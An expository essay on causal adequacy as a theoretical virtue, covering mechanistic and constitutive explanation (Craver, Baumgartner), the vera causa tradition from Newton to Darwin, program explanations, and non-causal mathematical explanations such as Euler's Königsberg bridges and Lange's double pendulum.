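# Causal adequacy and explanations that do not cause what they explain

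## What causal adequacy is, and what it is a property of

A theory or explanation is causally adequate when the factors it cites could plausibly have produced what it is meant to explain. Philosophers of science developed this standard for theories about causes, such as theories of why continents move or why children resemble their parents. They list it with other merits of theories, called theoretical virtues, such as fit with the evidence, consistency and simplicity.

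Many explanations do not cause what they explain. A mathematician can explain why a puzzle has no solution by proving a theorem. A woman who has taken a new job may give her reasons only weeks later, when a friend asks. Engineers may explain why a machine-learning model refused someone a loan by fitting a simpler model to its outputs and using that model to identify the reasons. It is unclear which of these explanations should have to meet a standard made for causes, and the word "causal" makes the question harder because it covers several claims.

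Suppose a geologist writes a report attributing an earthquake to waste water that a drilling company pumped into a deep well nearby. Readers then learn from the company's logs that the pumping began a month after the earthquake. They now have a causal objection to the report, although the report itself did not cause the earthquake and nobody expected it to.

The *target* of an explanation (the "explanandum" in philosophy) is the event, fact or behaviour to be explained, here the earthquake. The *cited factors* (the "explanans") are what the explainer, here the geologist, attributes the target to. In this case they are the water and the pressure it put on the rock, rather than the sentences about them. The complaint against the report is about the water and the earthquake, not the paper and ink.

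### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls an explanation causal may have any of these claims in mind:

1. The explanation itself, as a text or an utterance, caused the target.
2. The cited factors caused the target.
3. The explanation describes how the target works.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, an analyst might publish a note predicting that depositors will run on a bank on Friday because its loans have gone bad. The loans are in fact sound, but depositors read the note, panic, and queue for their money on Friday. The note caused the run it set out to explain, which is unusual, but its explanation is still wrong because the bank had no bad loans. The geologist's report could also be right or wrong about the cause it names without affecting anything.

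Philosophers call a description of how the target works a constitutive explanation. For example, a seismologist can trace how a rupture spreads along a fault and sends waves through the surrounding rock. This explanation could be right in every detail without identifying what set the rupture off. A report could also identify the trigger correctly and include nothing about ruptures or waves.

Causal adequacy normally requires only that the factors an explanation cites *could plausibly* have caused the target, not that they did. The date of the text is therefore irrelevant. A historian writing about a war three centuries later can give a causally adequate account of it, provided that the factors she cites were in place before the war.

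The word "explanation" has two uses. People say that the slipping of a fault explains an earthquake, and they also say that a geologist's report explains it. In the first use, the explanation is a fact in the world that exists whether or not anyone describes it. The philosophers of science Wesley Salmon and Carl Craver both drew attention to this use, which Salmon called the "ontic" conception of explanation. In the second use, the explanation is a representation of those facts, such as a report, a diagram, an equation or a thought. Causal adequacy has to be a property of representations, because only a representation can be mistaken. But whether a representation is adequate depends on the facts it represents, just as a map's accuracy depends on where the roads run. It doesn't depend on how well the explanation is written, so a muddled report may still cite the right factor.

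### Keas's definition, and the continents

This report takes its definition of causal adequacy from the historian and philosopher of science Michael Keas. His *Systematizing the theoretical virtues* (2017) sorts twelve virtues into four classes. Keas says a theory has causal adequacy if it specifies "causal factors that plausibly produce the effects in need of explanation". He places it in the evidential class, between evidential accuracy and explanatory depth. Evidential accuracy is fit with the data, whatever the theory's causal claims. Explanatory depth is roughly how far back a causal history goes or how many what-if questions the theory can be used to answer. Keas holds that each of these virtues typically presupposes the one before it, but this ordering is open to dispute where an explanation cites no causes.

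A theory can fit the observations without being causally adequate. In 1609 and 1610 Galileo's telescope revealed phases of Venus that Ptolemy's Earth-centred system could not accommodate. Two other systems could. Copernicus had the Earth circling the Sun, while Tycho Brahe had the planets circling the Sun and the Sun circling a motionless Earth. Fit with the observations gave astronomers too little reason to choose Copernicus's system over Tycho's. Kepler insisted that they also ask whether the causal components of each system were physically plausible, which was in effect a demand for causal adequacy.

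Keas's main example is continental drift. Alfred Wegener's theory had modest evidence from the start, since the coastlines of separate continents have complementary shapes and their rocks and fossils match. But it lacked a credible account of the force that moved the continents. Wegener conceded the gap and called the question premature, arguing that geologists should first establish that the displacements were real and what form they took. Critics complained about the missing mechanism for decades. Then studies of ancient magnetism in rocks and of the spreading sea floor greatly enlarged the evidence, and in the late 1960s geologists widely accepted the updated theory, plate tectonics. Keas notes that the theory still lacked causal adequacy when they accepted it. Evidence pointing to convection currents in the hot, soft mantle under the plates came only later.

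The case shows that scientists will accept a theory without causal adequacy if the fit is good enough. It also shows, though Keas does not develop the point, that whether a theory is causally adequate depends on what it is meant to explain. Wegener did cite a factor that could have produced the matching fossils on two sides of an ocean, namely that the land was once joined. But his critics were asking what caused the land to move, and for that he had no factor to offer. They could reply that a movement no known force could bring about is not a plausible cause of anything, including the fossils. That is a fair reply, but it makes the adequacy of one explanation depend on whether a second is available, and few explanations would meet that demand if it were repeated indefinitely.

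"Plausibly" carries much of the weight in the definition, and Keas leaves it fairly loose. He allows, following the philosopher Helen Longino, that the factors may form a web of mutual influence rather than a single chain. He also allows that an appeal to geometry, such as explaining a free particle's path by the shape of spacetime, might count as causally adequate "in a broad sense", which stretches the term to cover explanations with no producing factor in them. (The narrower sense is the useful one for telling the kinds apart.)

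As a way to decide what is plausible, he points to robustness analysis, as the philosopher Michael Weisberg describes it. Modellers build a varied set of models of the same phenomenon and look for a structure common to all of them. If the set is varied enough, Weisberg argues, the phenomenon very likely has a corresponding causal structure. That condition matters because models that differ in their details may all share the same mistaken assumption.

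### What could have produced the target, and what did

In a variant of the earthquake story, the company began pumping a year before the earthquake, at pressures that have set off earthquakes elsewhere. The geologist's report is now causally adequate. But the fault was also under natural strain and might have slipped that day without the pumping. It therefore remains open whether the water was the *actual cause*, meaning a factor that did produce the target on this occasion. More evidence that water *can* set off earthquakes would not settle that question.

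The distinction has a long history in discussions of the "true cause", or *vera causa*. Isaac Newton's first rule of reasoning admits only causes "both true and sufficient to explain their phenomena". Newton stated this as a hypothesis in the first edition of his *Principia*, in 1687, and made it a rule in the second, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Newton's Regulae Philosophandi*. A cause that would account for everything if it were present is sufficient, but it may not be true. In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill remarked that Newton had not defined a true cause very explicitly. He took the point of the maxim to be that the supposed cause must be open to proof by evidence other than its success in explaining the phenomenon.

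The astronomer John Herschel, whose *Preliminary Discourse* of 1830 Darwin read at Cambridge, used an example to distinguish the conditions. The Earth's orbit was slowly becoming more nearly circular. Herschel reasoned that this would reduce the sunlight the Earth receives, so astronomers had found a real cause acting in the right direction to explain a change of climate. He treated whether it was strong enough as a separate question, writing, "Its adequacy is another consideration." He advised looking first among causes that experience has shown to exist and to produce similar effects.

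Later writers divide the work into three tasks: showing that the cause exists, that it is competent to produce the effect, and that it did produce the effect in the case at hand. The historian Jon Hodge found this plan in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and traced it to Herschel and the geologist Charles Lyell. On Hodge's reading, Darwin argues in chapters one to three that natural selection exists, in chapters four to eight that it can form new species, and in chapters nine to thirteen that it did form the known species, living and extinct.

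In a draft paper, *Charles Darwin and Sir John F. W. Herschel*, Pence (2015) accepts most of this as a reading of Darwin but rejects it as a reading of Herschel. Pence argues that, for Herschel, being a true cause was a minimal requirement that a hypothesis had to meet before anyone tested it, and adequacy belonged to the testing. The orbit example supports him, since Herschel calls the cause real while leaving its adequacy undecided. The two readings differ over what the Latin phrase included. On both, whether a cause exists is a separate question from whether it is adequate, and Herschel's own objection to Darwin makes sense only if the questions are separate. In the margin of his copy of the *Origin*, he noted that Darwin admitted an unknown cause of the small differences between individuals and yet claimed natural selection as a "sufficient theory" of what resulted from them. Pence takes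 this as a complaint about adequacy, since Herschel could grant that selection was at work and still deny that it was enough without an account of how the variations arise.

Darwin's theory of heredity, pangenesis, fared worse. He proposed that every cell throws off tiny particles, "gemmules", which circulate, multiply, gather in the reproductive organs and direct growth in the offspring. This accounted for family resemblance, the regrowth of lost limbs and the return of ancestral traits after several generations. Novick and Scholl show in *Presume It Not* that Darwin's contemporaries would not accept the hypothesis on those grounds. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it grouped the facts better than any earlier attempt, but objected that every element of it was an inference. Nobody had independent evidence that gemmules existed, or that they could circulate intact or divide.

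Philosophers would call pangenesis, at best, a *how-possibly* explanation, which describes a way the target could have come about, rather than a *how-actually* explanation, which describes how it did. Causal adequacy is a merit that a how-possibly explanation can have, and whether pangenesis had it depends on how strictly one reads "could". If gemmules had all the powers that Darwin gave them, they would produce the effects. But the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan later pointed out that hereditary particles can account for anything if the theorist may give them whatever attributes the explanation needs. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino was stricter than Lewes and found it absurd that lifeless particles should multiply as living bacteria do. Delpino's stricter reading seems right, because on the looser one any sufficiently inventive theorist could produce a causally adequate explanation.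 An explanation should therefore count as causally adequate only if there is independent support for the existence and powers of the factors it cites.

It is less clear how much an explanation gains by passing. Keas describes theoretical virtues as traits that show a theory to be probably true or worth accepting. The philosopher James Woodward takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, Woodward (2024) argues that having a potential explanation, meaning a set of claims that would explain the target if they were true, is a reason to investigate those claims but, for the most part, no reason to believe them. Similarly, it would be very convenient if doctors could predict diabetes or schizophrenia from a handful of genes, but that convenience is no evidence that they can. In fact, the genetic influences involve very large numbers of genes, each with a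 small effect. Woodward thinks scientists should set out the competing potential explanations and look for further evidence until only one is left.

Novick and Scholl take a position between the two. They allow explanatory success to count towards the claim that a cause was responsible, once other evidence has established that the cause exists and is competent. But they add that a rival nobody has thought of could still turn out to be responsible, because several causes can often produce indistinguishable effects. Woodward's caution looks right about causal adequacy specifically. A factor that could not have produced the target did not produce it, so clearly failing the test rules an explanation out. Passing it does not rule out other factors that could also have produced the target.

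### Dependence and intervention

Woodward's theory of explanation gives a way to check whether a factor can make a difference. On this account, explaining something means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

A car stops on the motorway with an empty tank and its fuel gauge at zero. The stop shows *counterfactual dependence* on the petrol, meaning that the car would have kept going had there been petrol in the tank. The stop does not depend on the needle in the same way, even though a needle at full usually means a full tank. We can see this by considering an *intervention*, which is a change made to one factor alone, so that any effect on the target runs through that factor. If the driver pushes the needle to full with a finger, the car stays where it is, but if she pours petrol into the tank, it starts. The empty tank caused both the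 zero reading and the stop.

Novick and Scholl describe biologists using this kind of reasoning to show that DNA is competent to carry heredity. In 1928 Frederick Griffith injected mice with living bacteria from a harmless strain of pneumonia and dead bacteria from a dangerous one. The living bacteria became dangerous, so something had passed to them from the dead ones. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues extracted DNA from the dangerous strain and found that the extract brought about the same change, but sceptics suspected that traces of protein in it were responsible. The group then treated the extract with an enzyme known to destroy DNA but not protein, and the effect disappeared. Later extracts contained no more than 0.02 per cent protein and still worked. Even then one critic suggested that the DNA might merely be shielding an active protein, which shows how hard it is to change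 one factor and nothing else.

Sometimes the change occurs without an experimenter. Calvin Bridges studied fruit flies in which a mother's two X chromosomes had failed to separate, so some of her eggs carried both and some carried neither. Eggs of the same parentage differed only in where their X chromosomes came from, and the flies' eye colour varied with the X chromosomes they inherited.

Experiments like these establish what a factor can do, but not how much of heredity is due to DNA. Biologists for a time presumed that DNA was the sole basis of heredity. Recent work on epigenetic marks, chemical changes that can affect inheritance without altering the DNA sequence, has put that presumption in doubt, but not DNA's competence.

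Counterfactual dependence also does not always pick out the actual cause. Suppose a car's tank ran dry at noon, and an anti-theft device was set to cut the engine at 12:01. At 12:05 the car is standing still because the tank is empty, but the device would have stopped it even if the tank had been full. Philosophers call this preemption. A common repair is to ask what would have happened with a full tank if the device had stayed idle, as it actually did. The car would have kept moving, so with the device held idle, its standing still does depend on the empty tank.

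## Saying what brought something about and saying how it works

The empty tank came before the car stopped, and a true cause of the earthquake would have to come before the earthquake. But many scientific explanations cite nothing earlier than what they explain. An *etiological* explanation cites the earlier causes that brought something about, while a *constitutive* explanation describes the thing's parts and their activities. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, by Craver, Glennan and Povich, traces this distinction to a 1984 book by Wesley Salmon.

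Suppose a dog lunges at a woman and her heart begins to race. Her adrenal glands have released adrenaline, which has made the cells that set the heart's rhythm fire faster. This is an etiological explanation of why her heart sped up. An explanation of how a heart pumps, by contrast, is constitutive. Blood collects in the two upper chambers and passes into the two lower ones. When the muscle around the lower chambers contracts, the pressure shuts the valves behind the blood and opens the valves ahead of it, so the blood can only go forward into the arteries. This explanation leaves out the dog and the adrenaline, and it would be the same if her heart had never raced.

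We can ask either kind of question about the same organ. How adrenaline speeds up a heart calls for a constitutive explanation, which describes receptors on cells and what they do. How the heart came to have valves calls for an etiological one, which describes the growth of the embryo. The explanation also depends on which activity is being explained. Craver and colleagues define a mechanism as a collection of things whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon, and they point out that a worm as such has no mechanism, only mechanisms for the things it does. A heart pumps blood and also makes the sounds a doctor hears through a stethoscope, and a good account of the sounds would include different details from a good account of the pumping.

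Salmon treated both kinds as aspects of a single "causal-mechanical" form of explanation. This leaves unclear how far a constitutive explanation has to meet causal standards, since the parts it cites do not cause the thing they make up.

### Why parts do not cause their whole

Craver and colleagues deny that the contraction of the heart muscle causes the heartbeat, though people naturally say that it does. They draw on the philosopher David Lewis's view that a cause and its effect must be distinct events, which means that they cannot overlap. Speaking a whole sentence, for example, does not cause the speaking of its first half. A heartbeat includes the contraction, so if the contraction caused the heartbeat, it would have to cause itself along with the rest of the beat.

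Craver and colleagues make the point with a nerve impulse, in which the voltage across a cell's membrane rises, peaks and falls. The rise causes the peak and the fall, but it does not cause the impulse, because it is the impulse's first stage.

Another reason is that causes come before their effects, whereas a change in the whole happens at the same time as the changes in its parts. The opening and closing of the heart's valves makes up a heartbeat and happens during it, even though the valves themselves existed for years beforehand.

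People often talk as if wholes and parts act on each other, saying for example that the racing of the woman's heart made its valves snap shut more often. Craver and the philosopher William Bechtel translate such remarks into a causal claim joined to a constitutive one. The causal claim is that adrenaline made the muscle contract more often, which made the valves shut more often. The constitutive claim is that the racing consists of these faster contractions and closures. So causation in a heart runs from outside events to the parts and from one part to another.

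### Craver's test of mutual manipulability

Some parts of a thing have nothing to do with a given activity. A heart has fat on its surface, and a description of how the heart pumps can leave it out. Philosophers call a part *constitutively relevant* when it belongs in the explanation. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test for this, based on experiments that neuroscientists already do. The part is relevant if three conditions hold:

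1. It is a part of the whole.
2. Some change to the part's activity changes what the whole does.
3. Some change to what the whole does changes the part's activity.

Craver and colleagues illustrate the test with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. One of the neurons that respond to the touch is ALML. To check the second condition, an experimenter can destroy or silence this neuron, tap the worm's head, and see whether the worm still backs away. She can also pass a current into the neuron and see whether the worm backs away without a tap. To check the third, she taps the head so that the worm backs away, and records whether the neuron fires. Craver called the test *mutual manipulability* because it looks for changes in both directions, from neuron to behavior and from behavior to neuron.

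Changes in blood flow show why one direction might not be enough. Getting someone to perform a mental task increases blood flow in the brain, which scanners can detect, but preventing the increase would not stop the person from doing the task. Craver therefore excluded blood flow from the mechanism, and *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes that passage against him. His stated rule was that a part is relevant if it passes in both directions and irrelevant if it fails in both. Blood flow passes in only one, and Craver and colleagues say that the rule leaves such cases open. Baumgartner and Casini reply that Craver could exclude blood flow only by using a stricter test than the one he now says he proposed. They seem right on this point, since a test that left blood flow undecided would be of little use for sorting mechanisms from their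 side effects.

### The objection that nobody can change only the whole

Craver took his notion of changing something from Woodward's theory, in which an intervention on one factor may affect the target only through that factor. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), argue that such an intervention is impossible when the factor is a whole and the target is one of its parts.

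Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Cells at the base of the leaf release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. These changes make up the folding. An experimenter who wants to show that the ion release is relevant to the folding must intervene on the folding and see whether the ion release changes. The obvious way is to touch the leaf. But the folding cannot change unless something in the parts changes too, a relation that philosophers call *supervenience*. So whatever changes the folding also changes some part, and there are only three ways in which it might do so:

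- The touch changes the folding, which then changes the part.
- The touch changes the part, which then changes the folding.
- The touch changes each of them by a separate route.

The first two arrangements make the whole and its part cause and effect, which Craver denies they can be. In the third, the touch affects the part by a route that bypasses the folding, so it is not an intervention on the folding in Woodward's sense. The same reasoning applies to any whole and its parts. If Craver's third condition is necessary for relevance, then no part is constitutively relevant to what the whole does, and there are no constitutive explanations.

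The objection applies only to changing the whole. A part can often change without the whole changing, so Baumgartner and Gebharter see no similar obstacle to an experimenter who blocks the ion channels and watches the leaf.

One way out is to accept that constitution is a kind of causation. The philosopher Bert Leuridan takes this view and holds that a whole and its relevant parts cause each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter agree that this removes the contradiction, but the resulting causes would overlap their effects, act on them instantly and be affected by them in return. Few philosophers of mechanisms have been willing to accept such causes.

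Woodward proposed another solution in 2011, when he relaxed his definition so that an intervention on a factor may also affect the target through whatever the factor supervenes on. Touching the leaf then counts as an intervention on the folding. But Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions, so the folding also counts as a cause of the ion release. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore propose a further change to the definitions, requiring an effect to come strictly later than its cause, so that overlapping changes don't count as causal.

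### Causal betweenness

Craver and colleagues accept that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts, but they deny that experimenters ever try to. Tapping the worm's head starts the reversal rather than acting on it as a whole, and the experimenter then observes what happens along the way.

They therefore describe a phenomenon as a process with an input and an output, which for the worm are the tap and the backward movement. The tap, the firing of the neuron and the movement are distinct events that follow one another, so each can cause the next. On this view, a part is constitutively relevant when its activity lies *causally between* the input and the output. The philosopher Totte Harinen presents a similar idea in *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2018). For the heart, the input could be blood arriving from the veins and the output blood leaving through the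 arteries. The opening of a valve lies between the two.

The experiments stay the same under this description, but each now tests an ordinary causal claim:

- *Blocking.* Supply the input while preventing the part from acting, and see whether the output changes.
- *Stimulating.* Make the part act directly, and see whether the output follows.
- *Activating.* Supply the input, and see whether the part acts while the output comes about.

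Craver and colleagues add a matching condition that the part must do the same kind of thing, to a similar degree, in all of the experiments. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, and an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron with a steady train of pulses. She might report that the neuron was "activated" both times, but she has not shown that the bursts make the worm turn. The degree matters too. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation of ALML can kill the cell, but brushing the head cannot kill it.

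The reply answers the charge of incoherence because it no longer relies on an impossible intervention. It also explains why the experiments are evidence. If the tap makes the neuron fire, and the firing makes the worm reverse, then the tap plausibly has its effect through the neuron.

But the reply gives up some of what the original test was meant to provide. Baumgartner and Casini argue that it turns constitutive explanation into a kind of causal explanation, whereas Craver had set out to describe a separate kind. They also point out that an experimenter who taps the worm changes only the input. To change the phenomenon itself, meaning the way the worm's movement depends on taps, she would have to do something like rewire its brain. The criticism is fair about the evidence for relevance, since the new experiments are only causal experiments. But it does not affect the relation between part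 and whole, so the opening of a valve is still part of the heartbeat and not a cause of it.

Baumgartner and Casini's other main complaint is that the new criterion can show that a part is relevant but never that it is irrelevant. Craver and colleagues made it one-sided on purpose, because some relevant parts fail the experiments. Removing one of a person's two kidneys, for example, may make no difference, because either can keep the blood plasma at the right concentration. The second kidney is a backup, like the anti-theft device in the stopped car. Their other example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting in the frame that holds the axle between the pedals. Without it, the bicycle will not move when the rider pedals. But pedalling does not change the bracket, and no one can make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket.

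The bracket also raises a question about what "causally between" means. Baumgartner and Casini consider three readings and find fault with each. On the simplest, a part is between if the input affects it and it affects the output. Then the activating experiment and either of the others would be enough, and the matching condition would be unnecessary. On a stricter reading, a single process must run from the input through the part to the output. A part can meet the first reading without meeting this one. Suppose a drug lowers a hormone, and hair regrows only when the hormone falls below a certain level. If the drug can never bring the hormone down that far, it affects the hormone and the hormone affects hair, but the drug doesn't affect hair.

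Baumgartner and Casini also construct a case in which all the experiments succeed although no influence ever passes through the part. The input can reach the output by two routes, one through the part under test and the other through a second part. What depends on what varies with the background conditions:

| Background | What makes the part active | What produces the output | Experiment that succeeds |
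|---|---|---|---|
| A | The background alone | The part and the second part together | Blocking |
| B | Nothing, unless an experimenter stimulates it | The part | Stimulating |
| C | The input | The second part | Activating |

There is no background in which the input drives the part and the part also drives the output. An experimenter who ran each experiment in the background that suits it would wrongly conclude that the part belongs to the mechanism. She could avoid the mistake by keeping the background fixed, blocking the route through the second part, and checking whether the input still affects the output. Baumgartner and Casini say that under ideal conditions such a test can exclude parts as well as include them. Combined with this test, the stricter reading looks like the best version of the reply, and it restores much of the new criterion's lost power to exclude parts.

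Neither reading covers the bracket, because pedalling does not act on it. Craver and colleagues could read "between" more broadly, to include stable conditions that the process needs. But then gravity and friction from the road would also count as parts of a moving bicycle's mechanism, and few people would call them that. It seems better to call the bracket a condition for the mechanism to work, which a useful explanation of bicycles will still mention.

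Baumgartner and Casini prefer a rival account, the *No De-Coupling* theory, which defines the relevant parts using the fact behind the original objection, that nothing can change a whole without changing some of its parts. The relevant parts must belong to a set with no superfluous members, and every cause of a change in the whole must also change at least one member. This must remain true however many further causes of the whole researchers discover. The definition keeps constitution separate from causation, and it includes both kidneys and excludes the bracket. But researchers can support such a claim only by repeatedly looking for a cause that changes the whole without changing the proposed parts, and failing to find one. Even then, they would know that the whole and the parts change together, but would still have to find out how the parts affect one another.

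### Program explanations

A closed glass flask of water cracks when the water boils because fast-moving molecules strike the glass and break the bonds that hold it together. It is also correct, and usually more helpful, to say that the flask cracked because the water was at boiling point. But being at boiling point is not something that strikes the glass alongside the molecules.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, the philosophers who devised this example, call the second statement a *program explanation*. A computer program ensures that a certain result will appear, while the electronics produce it. In the same way, the water's being at boiling point ensures that some molecules or other will strike hard enough to crack the flask. In *Program Explanation*, Jackson and Pettit reject the assumption that a property can be causally relevant only if it is causally *efficacious*, meaning that it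 produces the effect itself.

In a later paper, *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit says that a higher-level property programs for an effect if the lower-level state that actually realises the property brings the effect about, and any other state that could have realised it would have done so too. The boiling of the water programs for the flask's breaking if every arrangement of molecules that amounts to boiling would have cracked the flask. A property makes a difference to the effect only if, in addition, its absence would have ensured the absence of the effect. If someone had been standing by with a hammer, ready to smash the flask if the water did not boil, the boiling would still have programmed for the breakage but would not have made a difference to whether the flask broke.

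These explanations combine the relations that Salmon separated. The boiling is made up of the motion of the molecules, so the two are related as whole and parts. The crack is a separate event that the molecules cause. Someone who cites the boiling is therefore describing the cause of the crack at a higher level than the one at which the glass breaks. The description adds something that a list of collisions would leave out, which is that if these particular molecules had missed, others would have cracked the flask instead. (How closely a cause should be described to fit its effect is a question philosophers discuss under the name of proportionality.)

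The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if the lower-level cause is enough to bring about the effect, the higher-level property contributes nothing further to causing it. Pettit thinks program explanations avoid this problem. In his view, the boiling ensures that molecules capable of breaking the glass are present, so it helps explain the break without being a rival cause.

That answer is convincing for the flask, but a property can ensure that a producing cause is present without explaining anything. The property of *containing something that is about to crack the glass* does this, yet citing it explains nothing, because it guarantees the crack merely by what the words mean. The boiling is different because we can identify it without mentioning cracks, change it by turning down the heat, and measure it with a thermometer. A program explanation can therefore be causally adequate even though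 the factor it cites does not produce the effect, provided we have independent reason to think that the factor ensures that a producing cause is present. A mathematical explanation differs in that the fact it cites need not ensure the presence of any cause.

### Which causal tests a mechanism has to pass

In the seventeenth century William Harvey and René Descartes disagreed about how the heart works. Both believed that the blood circulates, and both described the heart's chambers and valves. Harvey held that the heart drives blood out by contracting, while Descartes held that the heart's heat makes incoming blood expand and force its way out. Both gave constitutive explanations, which did not require them to claim that the chambers caused the heartbeat. Descartes was still wrong about a cause, because although liquids expand when warmed, the heart is hardly warmer than the rest of the body,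 and the expansion is far too slight to drive blood through the body.

A description of a mechanism can therefore be challenged on causal grounds at every step from one part to the next. The parts need independent evidence, which Darwin's gemmules lacked. At each step, intervening on the earlier event should change the later one unless a backup takes over. The steps must also work together under the same conditions, because if each one holds only under different conditions, the whole process never happens. The same standards apply to descriptions of a circuit in a neural network, which is a group of internal components that carry out a task together.

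A mechanism that passes these tests could work as described, but a particular heart may rely partly on a pacemaker or an artificial valve.

An explanation of how something works must meet every causal demand except that the parts bring about the whole. Objecting to Harvey that the contraction did not come before the heartbeat would be a mistake, but a critic could properly ask whether the contraction came before the blood left the heart, and whether the blood would have stayed there if the muscle had been still.

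## Explanations that cite no causes

A mother tries to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, and fails. The obvious explanation is that 3 does not divide 23, since 23 = 3 × 7 + 2, and this fact of arithmetic does not cause anything. A description of how she handed out the strawberries, however, would have to pass the same causal tests as Harvey's account of the heart.

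The example comes from the philosopher Marc Lange's *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (2013). He thinks it is a *non-causal explanation*, meaning its force does not come from describing what caused the target. An explanation can use mathematics and still be causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of Halley's comet, whose orbit takes about 75 years. Astronomers need mathematics to explain that figure, but they use it to describe a cause, the pull of gravity on the comet.

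### The bridges of Königsberg

In the eighteenth century, seven bridges joined the four land masses of the Prussian town of Königsberg. An island in the river had two bridges to the north bank, two to the south bank, and one to the land on the east. Each bank also had one bridge to the eastern land. Nobody had managed to walk through the town crossing every bridge exactly once, and in 1735 the mathematician Leonhard Euler considered why.

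If a walker crosses every bridge exactly once, then each time she arrives at a land mass where the walk neither starts nor ends, she has to leave by another bridge. She uses the bridges there in pairs, so their number must be even. Where she starts, her first departure has no arrival to pair with, and where she ends, her last arrival has no departure. If these are two different places, each must have an odd number of bridges. If she ends where she began, the first departure pairs with the last arrival, and every land mass must have an even number.

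The walk is therefore possible only if exactly two land masses have an odd number of bridges, or none do. In Königsberg the island had five bridges and the other three land masses had three each, so all four numbers were odd.

If someone had been shooting at everyone who tried the walk, that would also have explained why nobody completed it. But a luckier walker might then have succeeded, whereas the arrangement of the bridges makes the walk impossible for anyone.

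### Equilibria

Equilibrium explanations describe where a system settles without describing how it got there. Potochnik, in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, asks why a cup of coffee is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. The answer is that the office is at 70 degrees and the coffee has been sitting there for hours. This leaves out the coffee's initial temperature and how it lost its heat. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1983 that equilibrium explanations are not causal, but Woodward and the philosopher Jaakko Kuorikoski count them as causal. They seem right about the coffee, because warming the room would change the temperature at which the coffee settles.

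Lange gives a harder case, the double pendulum. One weight hangs on a rod from a pivot, a second weight hangs on a rod from the first, and both swing in a single vertical plane. The pendulum has four equilibria, positions in which the weights will stay if placed there at rest. In all four, both rods are vertical, each pointing either up or down.

A physicist can explain this causally. Let α and β be the angles of the upper and lower rods from the downward vertical, *m* and *M* the upper and lower weights' masses, *L* and *K* the rods' lengths, and *g* the strength of gravity. The potential energy is

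U = −(*m* + *M*)*gL* cos α − *MgK* cos β.

The weights stay at rest where the energy's rate of change with each angle is zero. This requires (*m* + *M*)*gL* sin α = 0 and *MgK* sin β = 0, so each angle must be 0° or 180°, which gives four combinations. The explanation is causal because the formula for U describes the pull of gravity on the two weights.

The other explanation does not use that formula. Turning either rod through a full circle brings it back to where it started, so the possible positions form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. One angle runs around the ring and the other around the tube. Treating the energy at each position as a height gives this surface hills and valleys. On a torus, the number of low points, minus the number of saddle points (shaped like mountain passes), plus the number of high points, is always zero. There must be at least one low point and one high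 point, so there must be at least two saddles, and therefore at least four equilibria. The same argument applies if the weights are lopsided or springs pull on them, although the equilibria move.

Lange's claim that the particular forces make no difference to this explanation is slightly too strong, because the counting rule assumes that every saddle is of the ordinary kind. An energy function on a torus can have only three stationary points if one of them is a more complicated saddle. The explanation therefore assumes that the forces do not produce such exceptional cases, but it assumes very little else about the forces.

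### Mathematics as a constraint on causes

On Lange's account, these explanations work by showing that the fact being explained was necessary in a stronger sense than any cause could make it. A dropped stone has to fall, given the law of gravity, but that law could have been different. No change in the laws of nature would have let the mother share 23 strawberries equally among three children. No force could untie a trefoil, the simplest knot in a closed loop of string, without cutting the string. The mathematical facts limit what any possible cause could do, whether or not that cause exists.

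The pendulum explanation also relies on a law of physics, Newton's second law, to connect stationary energy with staying at rest. Lange replies that this law constrains forces and does not describe any particular force. It would still have held if gravity had weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square. In his view it is less necessary than arithmetic but more necessary than the law of gravity.

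The explanations also depend on ordinary facts, such as strawberries not multiplying while the mother hands them out. Lange argues that the question takes these facts for granted. If a bridge had collapsed halfway through somebody's walk, the walk would not have counted as an attempt to cross those seven bridges. An explanation of why every attempt failed therefore need not include facts about when bridges collapse.

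He accepts that such an explanation can mention causes, and that having 23 strawberries was a cause of the mother's failure, because she would have succeeded with 24. But he thinks citing the number explains her failure by showing that success was mathematically impossible, not by identifying a cause.

He supports this with a point about coincidences. A physicist could calculate the equilibria of a simple double pendulum and of one with lopsided weights and springs, each from its own forces, and find at least four for both. From these calculations alone, the agreement looks like a coincidence, but the argument from the torus shows that it is not. Similarly, a full account of each failed walk in Königsberg would leave it looking like bad luck that every walker failed.

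Lange applies the label sparingly. Some cicadas emerge from the ground every 13 years, and biologists have suggested that natural selection favoured prime-numbered cycles because they reduce encounters with predators that also have regular cycles. Lange classes this explanation as causal because it describes selection acting on cicadas. He sees a mathematical explanation only for the narrower fact that prime cycles coincide less often with predators' cycles. For example, a 13-year cicada coincides with a predator on a four-year cycle every 52 years, whereas a 12-year cicada would do so every 12 years.

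### The reply that these explanations are causal after all

Lewis holds in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is "to provide some information about its causal history". The information need not name a cause. If a CIA agent was present when a head of state dropped dead, we may explain his presence by calling it a coincidence, which rules out a plot.

Lewis considers an apparent counterexample in which a collapsing star stops because the laws of quantum mechanics leave no denser state for it to enter. He replies that we have learned negative information about the causal history of the stopping, namely that it had no causes beyond those of the collapse itself. Skow points out in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?* that the physics is wrong. Denser states are available, and the star stops because the outward pressure of its electrons balances gravity, which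 is an ordinary causal explanation.

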